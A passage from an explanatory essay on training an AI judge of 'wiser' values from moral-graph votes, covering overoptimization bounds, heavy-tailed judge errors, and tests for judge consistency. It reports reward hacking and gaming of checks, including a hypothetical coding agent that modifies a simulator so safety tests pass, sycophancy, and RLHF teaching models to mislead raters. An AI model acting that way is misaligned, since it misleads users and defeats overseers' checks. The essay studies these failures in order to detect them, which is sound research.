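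The researchers attribute the decline to unrated items, which the training data constrain no better here than they do for a separate judge. Suppose two voters disagree about A and B, and nobody has rated C. The training loss is equally low whether the model outputs A and B half the time each or always outputs C. In any real dataset, nearly every possible answer is unrated, like C. In a small simulation, all three methods shifted a substantial share of the probability to outputs not in the data.

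They also found no visible relationship, among models of the same size, between a model's accuracy in ranking pairs and the quality of its own summaries. A developer therefore can't conclude from good accuracy on hidden edges of the moral graph that a chatbot trained on the other edges will give wise answers.

### How much can a given number of comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer relevant with probability p, so p measures how much the relevant answers overlap from one prompt to another. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in gold score is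 at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound is the lower of two limits. The first starts from a model with no information about the gold scores, whose answers are average. If the scores follow a bell curve, moving K nats away from that model can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average, and here n is about 2pM.

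The table gives the cap set by the data, and the amount of optimization at which the two limits meet.

| Comparisons | Overlap p | Cap on the gain | KL budget at the cap | Equivalent best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats | 545 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats | 56 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.5σ | 1.1 nats | 7 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 5.2σ | 13.3 nats | 1.6 million |
| 300,000 | 0.1 | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats | 163,000 |
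| 300,000 | 0.01 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats | 16,000 |

With 3,000 times as much data, the cap at p = 1 rises by less than 60%. Overlap matters much more when there is little data. If each of 100 comparisons is relevant to only 1% of contexts, choosing among more than about seven candidates gains nothing.

The moral graph's 100 edges connect only 85 cards, not 200, which by the same reasoning lowers the cap to about 3.0σ, even if every card is relevant in every context. More votes on the same pairs would make the edges more reliable but wouldn't raise the cap. However, the theorem assumes that nobody used information about quality to choose the pairs. GPT-4 proposed pairs in which it expected one value to be wiser, so its choices may contain information that the theorem leaves out.

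Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

This peak grew in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, that fit had an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But log M fit almost as well (0.990), and slightly better with noise added to the labels (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M. Each fit uses only ten models, so the experiment's firmest finding is that returns diminish very quickly.

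The researchers also needed the gold model to find the best N for each proxy. A developer with a wiser-than judge would have no such model, so they could easily stop optimizing too early or too late.

The theory and the experiment differ most on generalization. In the theory, an answer that nobody compared stays at the average, because comparisons of other answers contain no information about it. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on the test prompts, since none of their answers had been compared. The proxies did produce gains there, presumably because their base models represented the new answers as similar to rated ones.

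So the cap of 3.3σ is not a firm limit for a judge that reads text, because a base model that already represents wisdom well could take the judge past it. Under the theory's assumption, however, the ideal judge gives every unrated item an average score, so it never ranks one above an item that did well in the votes. A real judge may give an unrated card the highest score, and the gold score can then fall. Scoring uncertain candidates lower is one way to bring a real judge closer to the ideal one.

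### When a limit on KL divergence fails

Developers often penalize a model's KL divergence from the original model, in the hope that a model close to the original can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how common extreme errors are. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with stock market losses, and *light-tailed* if that chance shrinks quickly, as on a bell curve.

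Suppose the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of it overrating an output by more than t points is 1/t³. A model that produces an output overrated by 1,000 points once in every 100 answers raises its average score by about 10. The original model produces such outputs once in a billion answers, but because only 1% of answers change, the KL divergence from it is 0.15 nats. Producing outputs overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 answers would raise the average just as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. A model can therefore get an enormous score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in its answers. If the judge's errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing outputs overrated by 1,000 points in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

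Best-of-N has the same weakness. If the errors are independent of the gold scores and have a much heavier tail, the winner's average gold score eventually falls back to that of a random candidate as N grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent and light-tailed, the gold score can instead rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model overrates. The best input they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would take 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, but they could not search all possible texts, and a judge of values might have different errors.

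Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of the gold score. In one of their examples, the judge scores very good and very bad items exactly but is noisy about items near the average. Its highest scores then go to middling items, and choosing among more candidates doesn't help. A wiser-than judge could easily have the same problem if voters agree about obviously wise and obviously foolish values but split on the rest.

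### When the result is catastrophic

The decline in these experiments was mild, with somewhat worse summaries and odd answers to riddles. But *regret*, the gap between the best available result and the one optimization produces, can be large even when a judge's average error is tiny. The judge that overrated one phrase was wrong on only one draft in 1,000, yet best-of-5,000 nearly always picked a draft with that phrase. If those drafts are harmful, the judge's low average error does not prevent the harm.

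Similar failures can appear when developers reuse a judge. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that earlier work mostly evaluated the agent trained alongside a reward function. They examined failures that occur when a new agent trains from scratch on the finished reward function, in both simple grid-like tasks and simulated movement. Good results from training one chatbot with a wiser-than judge therefore don't show that the same judge is safe for training the next.

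In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a very capable system would cause a catastrophe by optimizing a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Only a competent agent could make these changes, which improve the score while increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

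They prove a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that the objective must contain if the result is to be acceptable:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) · [v·log₂(v/u) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

Here a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about whichever particular outcome is easiest, v is the lowest acceptable value of the result, and u is roughly the value of optimizing a random objective. If v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. The moral graph's votes, each with three possible answers, contain at most about 2,400 bits.

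The bound assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is plainly false of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays enormous, but their argument works only if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. A judge could also get much of the information from its base model, though we could not tell from the votes alone whether it was the right information.

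Aouad and colleagues discuss the earlier paper and use similar mathematics, but the two papers reach very different conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when the judge is no help. Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer then gets an average answer, so nothing is gained or lost. Marklund and colleagues assume that a powerful agent pursuing a random objective would reach outcomes far worse than the present. They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", which states that limited optimization can improve on the present, however little information the objective contains. The law guarantees that a suitable objective and amount of optimization exist, but doesn't show a developer how to find them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that, in many simpler environments, true performance often falls once optimization passes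 a critical point, and it derives a rule for stopping before then.

Which assumption fits a wiser-than judge depends on what the judge is used to choose. A chatbot's drafts of a values card about homework are mostly sensible, so picking the wrong one out of 500 would give a parent mediocre advice. The judge would also be scoring the text rather than its consequences, so Marklund and colleagues' theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem becomes relevant if a developer rewards a highly capable agent for bringing about whatever state of the world the judge scores as wisest.

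## Does optimizing for judged wisdom produce wisdom?

Suppose a judge predicted every vote correctly, eliminating the divergence between judge and raters that the overoptimization experiments measured. A chatbot trained to satisfy it would act on the values that voters call wiser. Whether those values are wise depends on how well the voters judge wisdom.

### From a life to a score

The study defines "wiser" in terms of people who have lived by both values. The judge's score is three steps removed from their experience, and each step introduces its own errors.

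| What the method uses | What it stands in for | Errors it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's verdict | The experience of someone who has lived by both values | Costs that appear only after months; stock ideas of what wise people do |
| A story GPT-4 wrote about a fictional person | A real change in someone's life | Causes and outcomes that the writer made up |
| A model's score | The stranger's verdict on the story | The base model's leanings; accidents of wording |

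If the errors at each step are independent and follow bell curves, the correlations multiply. Suppose each step has a correlation of 0.8, an invented and fairly generous figure. The score then correlates with wisdom at 0.8³, or 0.51. The top-scoring card out of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average in score but only about 1.3 in wisdom. Perfect imitation of the voters would raise that to 1.6. The rest of the shortfall comes from the first two steps, which nobody has measured.

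Assuming independence is also optimistic. If GPT-4's style influenced the votes, a judge that learns to reward that style will predict hidden votes better without getting better at recognizing wisdom.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes *MedEthEx*, an early attempt to automate moral expertise. A medical ethicist trained the program by scoring possible responses on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and marking the right response. On new cases, the program could only approximate what that ethicist would advise, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A wiser-than judge can learn from hundreds of voters, but it still approximates their judgments.

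### What the stories add

The instructions given to GPT-4 presupposed that each change was a gain, and no step covered what the person had lost. GPT-4's answer for the homework pair was that curiosity can drive achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.

The verdict depends on that empirical claim about motivation, but the story gives voters no evidence for it. The narrator is apparently an adult who already shares an interest in astronomy with a friend, while the boy in the scenario is ten and seems most interested in his computer.

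It would be just as easy to write the opposite story, in which a narrator who used to chase whatever seemed exciting, and who has a telescope and four half-finished courses, starts practising for twenty minutes every morning and finally gets good at something. If voters also found that narrator wiser, their votes would partly measure how persuasive a story is. Showing voters both versions would be a simple way to test this.

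Klingefjord and colleagues admit much of this. They call the method's susceptibility to model bias "an obvious drawback" and want more research on how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest eventually using real accounts from users' chats. That would help, but people whose change of values went badly may be less likely to describe it as becoming wiser.

Other research suggests the direction the bias might take. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested frontier models on 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had judged. Compared with those people, most models put more weight on care and fairness relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity. The two best-described changes in the moral graph fit this pattern. One moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth",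 which emphasizes personal conscience.

Two examples are weak evidence, and the voters were politically representative, so they may have agreed with the changes. But GPT-4 chose which changes to propose and then argued for them, so a model with these leanings could bias the graph even if everyone voted in line with their own views.

A language model used as the judge could add further biases. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a 2025 study in which four models were more likely than 285 Americans to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas. A judge with that bias might favor cards about patience and acceptance over cards about intervening.

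### What do people reward when they call someone wise?

*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) examines how people recognize wisdom. Participants in 16 samples compared ten people, including a scientist, a teacher, a 12-year-old and themselves. For each pair, they said who would be more likely to do things like think logically or care for others' feelings when facing a hard choice with no clear answer. They then rated how wise each person was.

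The 19 characteristics formed two groups. "Reflective Orientation" covers thinking before acting, using logic and past experience, and controlling one's emotions. "Socio-Emotional Awareness" covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives, and humility. Reflective Orientation correlated with ratings of wisdom at 0.47 and Socio-Emotional Awareness at 0.23.

Reflectiveness and socio-emotional awareness were also strongly correlated (0.69). When the researchers estimated both effects together, reflectiveness raised wisdom ratings (0.51), but socio-emotional awareness lowered them slightly (−0.15). Participants saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring, yet rated the scientist wiser. They gave the highest ratings to people who seemed high on both traits. The negative effect of socio-emotional awareness was significant in five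 of the eight cultural regions, but not in North America, where the moral graph's voters live.

The pattern was surprisingly stable across cultures. People in very different places seem to look for similar signs of wisdom, which should help a judge that has to work outside the United States. But if those signs are misleading, people across cultures will share the resulting errors, and collecting votes from more countries won't cancel them out.

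Participants also made these judgments from descriptions about a sentence long. A values card isn't much longer, and any language model can easily add signs of reflection to it, such as "pausing to weigh every perspective". The strong correlation between the two groups is consistent with a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every specific rating. A well-written card may therefore get credit for qualities it lacks.

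The study is limited as evidence about values cards because its participants were convenience samples and rated kinds of people, not values. Reflectiveness also accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in wisdom ratings (0.47² is 0.22), and it may well be part of real wisdom. People who look reflective probably tend to be reflective, but a model trained to look reflective may not be.

### AI advice that people rate above an expert's

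AI systems have done very well in several studies that asked people to compare their moral or personal advice with that of humans. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people one question each from an advice column, with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. They found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

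In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to compare explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one explanation and an undergraduate had written the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. GPT-4's explanations were about a quarter longer on average. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the result to style.

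Outperforming undergraduates is a fairly low bar, so Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. In an earlier study by the same team, 501 Americans also rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations slightly above other people's.

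In a later study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate. The model then answered 20 dilemmas from the column, all published after its release. The raters were 100 people from Prolific, 69 MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy.

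On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4 scored only 0.11 points higher than Appiah (d = 0.08), which was not significant. When raters had to choose between the two answers, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Prolific participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%, but only the Prolific result was significantly above half. GPT-4o's larger lead over Appiah may therefore be partly due to style, though the two studies used different models and questions, and the GPT-4 study had only 17 experts.

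In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 72.6% preferred to get advice from a human expert when asked before seeing any. Among people who saw both answers with their sources labeled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% among those who saw them without labels. So a verdict on moral advice also depends on who the reader thinks wrote it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent the agent seems, which its voice alone can affect.

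These studies show that AI systems can write moral advice that people value as highly as an expert's. They don't show that the advice is good, because the raters only read it and nobody had to live with the results of following it. The studies also give reason to doubt that quick ratings can make a model much wiser. By 2024, ordinary raters already rated advice from a model not trained on wisdom votes above a respected ethicist's. If those raters can no longer tell which advice is better, much of the gain from further training on their ratings may be in polish rather than wisdom.

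### What training for approval has done elsewhere

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Edelman and colleagues call it "a kind of reward hacking with humans in the loop". In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistake over a correct one. They also found that optimizing answers against a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

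In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's judgments. They gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. Training made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

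The same thing can happen in a product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In tests before the release, users had seemed to like the new version.

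The evidence most closely related to wisdom comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), which reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system. People who got sycophantic answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. On most accounts of wisdom, this made them less wise, yet they rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more.

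A wiser-than judge is less exposed to this in one way. Moral graph voters judged other people's values in a story, so no one was flattering them about their own quarrels. But a judge can still learn what a certain kind of person likes to hear. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity suggested by the prompt. One of the moral graph study's scenarios begins "I am a Christian girl". Given that context, a judge might rank values by how likely a Christian is to approve of them rather than by how much they would help her.

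Such failures would also be harder to detect when people are judging wisdom. Wen and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so they could measure how often people were misled. If a model learned to write values cards that merely convince people, its cards would get more votes, and there would be no answer key to check them against.

### Do contexts and values cards prevent this?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the moral graph should suffer less from overoptimization than ordinary preferences, because each value applies only in its context and contexts change during a conversation. A model is therefore less likely to push one value too far or apply it everywhere. They concede that overoptimization "could still occur within a particular context".

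This protects against a model applying a single value everywhere. A model that has learned to spark curiosity when helping with homework won't necessarily try to do so with someone who is panicking. The protection is strongest when the developer looks up the winning value in the graph instead of having a learned judge choose it.

Separating values by context does much less to protect against a judge's errors, because the same judge scores the cards in every context. If it overrates gentle, profound-sounding language, the cards it selects will differ from context to context but share that fault. Contexts also divide the already scarce votes, so the judge may be least reliable exactly where Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the problem remains. If a language model writes both the context and the answer, training could reward it for describing the situation in whatever way makes its answer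 score highest.

Their other reason is that people usually optimize goals or preferences, which are only proxies for what they care about, while values cards capture it much more closely. Edelman and colleagues develop this argument. Someone's choices can reflect impulse, addiction or social pressure, and a list of preferences doesn't distinguish these from values. If a user wants "healthy living", a system that understands values might find out that the user cares about joy and vitality, and so not just optimize blood test results.

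The moral graph study offers some support, since 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. People whose first answers were slogans were as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about. So a card probably describes what a person cares about better than a slogan or a click does.

But the claim is about the cards, and the judge learns from comparisons between cards. In one respect, those comparisons are further from their target than ordinary preference data. Someone who compares two chatbot answers reads the text that the developer wants to improve. A moral graph voter read a made-up story, and a model then has to apply the voter's verdict to real conversations. The judge's score may therefore be further from what people care about, even if the card is closer to it.

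Cards also list what a person attends to, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show what the model attended to. A model can write that it is looking for signs of the boy's real interest, and then give the advice it would have given anyway. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of such gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. A better target allows more optimization before the results get worse, but too much optimization will still make them worse.

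### Should a model aim for the judge's approval?

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more general objection to AI agents whose own goal is to get a high evaluation. He imagines a mother who could raise her son to care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, the son would behave the same either way. But if he cares about her evaluation, then as he gets cleverer he will notice mistakes in how she judges him and exploit them, because a mistake in his favor is as good to him as honest work. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for her mistakes.

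In the case of wisdom, one chatbot would look for a way to interest the boy in his homework, while another would look for the answer that the judge scores as wisest. Turner doubts that a cleverer judge would solve the problem, since an agent that knows how it is graded can design its proposals to exploit the grader. He objects to agents that pursue the evaluation itself, but explicitly leaves open using evaluators in training.

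Other researchers replied that the alternative has a similar weakness, because developers don't know how to give a model exactly the right values. If training sometimes rewards the wrong thing, the model may end up with a slightly wrong value and pursue it just as hard. They also argued that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors. Turner answered that an agent with roughly good values would try to avoid fooling itself, whereas an agent that wants a high grade would be glad to. His critics were not convinced, because an agent with a slightly wrong value has no reason to see that value as a mistake.

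The replies show that good values are hard to instil by any method, but they don't give a reason to make the judge's score a model's goal. A developer can act on Turner's argument by using the judge during training and not telling a deployed agent to maximize the judge's score. That isn't enough by itself, because the overoptimization experiments showed that gold scores can fall even when the model isn't trying to exploit the judge. No one has yet compared these ways of using a judge of wisdom.

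### A card that would score well

The card below is a candidate for the homework case, invented as an illustration. It doesn't come from the study, and no judge has scored it.

> **Honoring the Unfolding**
>
> ChatGPT should help the parent to trust who their child is becoming.
>
> - **MOMENTS** of stillness in which the parent senses the child's deeper rhythm
> - **TENSIONS** between discipline and curiosity that soften when held together
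> - **INSIGHTS** that arise when the parent lets go of a fixed outcome
> - **A SENSE OF PEACE** that comes from honoring both structure and freedom

This card could plausibly beat both "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". It mentions both, so it seems to balance them, which is one of the study's two routes to greater wisdom. It sounds reflective and caring, the combination Rudnev and colleagues' participants rated highest. GPT-4 could easily write a story in which a worn-out parent discovers it and feels better.

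Nearly every item on the list is about how the parent feels, and none would help the parent notice that the boy can't do long division, or that he is on the computer because he is being bullied at school. The card presents discipline and curiosity as belonging together but doesn't indicate when to use each. If the homework were still unfinished at eight in the evening, a parent who had learned to choose by this card would need one of the other two cards to decide what to do. By the study's own definition, then, this card is not wiser than either of them.

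## How can the judge be tested where no ratings exist?

Training a wiser-than judge on 80 randomly chosen edges of the moral graph and testing it on the other 20 will overstate how well it generalizes. Each card appears in 2.4 edges on average, so most cards in the test edges will probably appear in training too. If "Igniting Curiosity" won its other comparisons, a judge can predict that it wins the hidden one from that record alone. A useful control is a rule that ignores the cards' text and picks whichever card won more often in training. The judge's accuracy suggests that it has learned something from the text only if it is higher than the rule's accuracy.

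Twenty edges are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. If the judge gets 15 right, its measured accuracy is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. And since every edge has a winner, the test can't show whether the judge also picks a winner when neither value is wiser.

### Harder splits

A harder test is to hold out whole values from training. Suppose 17 of the 85 cards are held out, along with every edge that touches them. If the edges are spread evenly over the pairs, about 64 remain for training, 32 compare a held-out card with a familiar one, and only 4 compare two held-out cards. Near-copies, such as the study's honesty cards, have to be all held out or all kept in training, because a held-out card isn't really new if the judge has trained on a near-copy of it. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, took the same precaution with ordinary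 questions by keeping all variants of a question on one side of each split.

The next step is to hold out whole contexts. The judge could train on the homework and abortion votes and be tested on the January 6 votes, but three scenarios allow only three such tests. The step after that is to hold out whole groups of raters, for example by training on one party's supporters and testing on the other's. This requires the individual votes, and with about 15 per edge, each party would have only a handful. The judge's score would also need a baseline, such as how often the two parties' majorities agree.

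The hardest split holds out people's later judgments. A researcher could train the judge on people's first votes and test it on what the same people say a year later, after trying to live by the new value. This test is the closest to the study's definition of "wiser", but it is also the slowest. Using historical texts, as ProgressGym does, avoids the wait, but later judgments aren't always wiser.

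Reward models can score much lower on unfamiliar test items. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests them mostly on prompts that no earlier benchmark had used, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Novelty explains only part of the drop, because the new benchmark also covers harder subjects. It also asks for the best of four answers instead of two, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%.

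RewardBench 2 has a test that would be worth copying for values, which uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among the right answers small. A version for values could use pairs that voters left unranked, such as curiosity and the healthy family environment, along with a card that nobody thinks applies.

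### Checks that need no ratings

Some mistakes are visible even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this idea by finding sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way and checking whether a model's answers are related the same way.

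The first test used Leela, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change the game, but it moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions. An evolutionary search for difficult positions found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling, but up to nine times as many large ones.

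The researchers also asked language models to forecast events. The table shows how often the models' answers strongly violated each rule. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
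| Records and running totals never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

These models are long out of date, so the exact rates matter little now. The more useful result is in the last column, where the instructions nearly solved the problem they targeted, but results on rewording got slightly worse and results on Bayes' rule did not improve. A developer who trains a judge to pass certain checks should therefore test it on other checks that were kept out of training.

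### Swapping the order

If a judge picks the first of two cards, it should pick the second when the developer swaps them. A pointwise judge always passes this test because it scores each card alone, but pairwise judges often fail. Shaik and colleagues tested four small open models on 534 pairs of answers, and swapping the order changed which answer the models preferred in 32% to 50% of cases. Repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, so chance variation was not the cause.

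Some commercial models' verdicts also depend on the order of the options. In a test on text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 order-dependent verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts and little overall bias. Because judges differ in this way, *BayesJudge* models each one's position bias separately. Before running a swap test, a developer should rerun the judge with nothing changed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 2.9% of one judge's verdicts changed on an identical rerun.

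The closest evidence to judgments of wisdom comes from *Do large language models rank moral values?*, which asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as disloyalty and unfairness, at six levels of severity. There were 60 sets of choices, one for each model, severity level and presentation order. In 36 sets, the model's majority choices fit a consistent ranking of the seven kinds. Only 8 passed a stricter test that required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the presentation order changed the ranking or where the choices failed to fit one.

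Averaging hid nearly all of this. After the researchers averaged each model's choices, four of the five models seemed to share almost the same ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual rankings. So a developer who averages over both orders, a common remedy for order effects, should still report how often the two orders disagree. The models answered without reasoning first and might be more stable if allowed to reason.

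When pointwise judges score answers against a written rubric, the order within the rubric can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing this order produced a different top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. A values card is also a list, so a developer should shuffle its lines and check whether the score changes.

### Rewording, cycles and stories

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is a rewording test that alters benchmark questions and answers in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing, adding typos and putting spaces around punctuation. A standard reward model lost 9 to 21 points of accuracy, depending on the subject, and 5 to 12 points from paraphrasing alone. In the mathematics questions, every correct solution happened to put its answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping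 the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Winning values cards could also share an accidental feature, such as a longer title, and swapping that feature between winners and losers would show whether the judge relies on it.

Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores helped only partly. On chat questions, it cut the accuracy loss from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93.6% to 90.5%.

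A related check is to make one card plainly worse and see whether its score rises, which would mean something is wrong. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions, and in 78 of 1,560 cases it denied bail to a suspect but approved it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. In the homework case, a developer could add a line to "Inspiring Discipline" about chances to embarrass the boy in front of his friends.

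Only pairwise judges can be checked for cycles, because scoring each item separately can't produce them. Random verdicts on three items would form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent triples on 4% to 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was highest when all three answers were about equally good, and order effects explained only part of the inconsistency. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers. A low average can hide documents with many cycles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and on the worst document, 30% of the triples formed cycles for one judge.

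The study's definition of "wiser" allows some cycles, and others may come from mixing several consistent rankings, so a cycle isn't always an error. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models and found intransitive patterns that persisted within a fixed prompt and order. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than one noisy ranking. Describing the models' choices on Moral Machine dilemmas took the equivalent of one to five rankings, and describing the human data took about 2.6. A wiser-than judge might similarly combine the rankings of voters who disagree. The cycles to worry about are those that appear even when the judge trains on one group's votes, in a single context and under several wordings.

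The last check applies only to judges that read a story along with the cards. The developer gives the judge the same pair of cards twice, once with a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity and once with a story about the reverse. If the judge picks the value the person moves to both times, it is rating how persuasive the stories are.

A judge can pass every one of these checks and still be wrong. In Shaik and colleagues' study, judges matched the reference answers on only 60% to 69% of pairs when swapping the order left the verdict unchanged, and on 47% to 51% when swapping changed it. A judge that ranked cards by how reflective they sound could put "Honoring the Unfolding" at the top every time, in any order and any wording.

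### Training two base models on the same votes

To look for the base-model leanings that Christian and colleagues found, a developer can train two judges on the same votes, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and compare their verdicts on thousands of unrated pairs.

When two judges disagree about a pair in which one value really is wiser, one of them is wrong. Their average error rate on such pairs is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of these pairs, they are wrong on at least 15% on average, and the developer knows this without collecting any votes.

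Agreement does not put an upper limit on the error rate, because the two judges will share some mistakes. Their base models were trained on much of the same text, and both judges were trained on the same votes. Some disagreement also has causes other than the base model. Training two copies of the Llama judge with different random seeds shows how much comes from chance. The way a judge computes its score also matters, as Razin and colleagues showed with their two designs.

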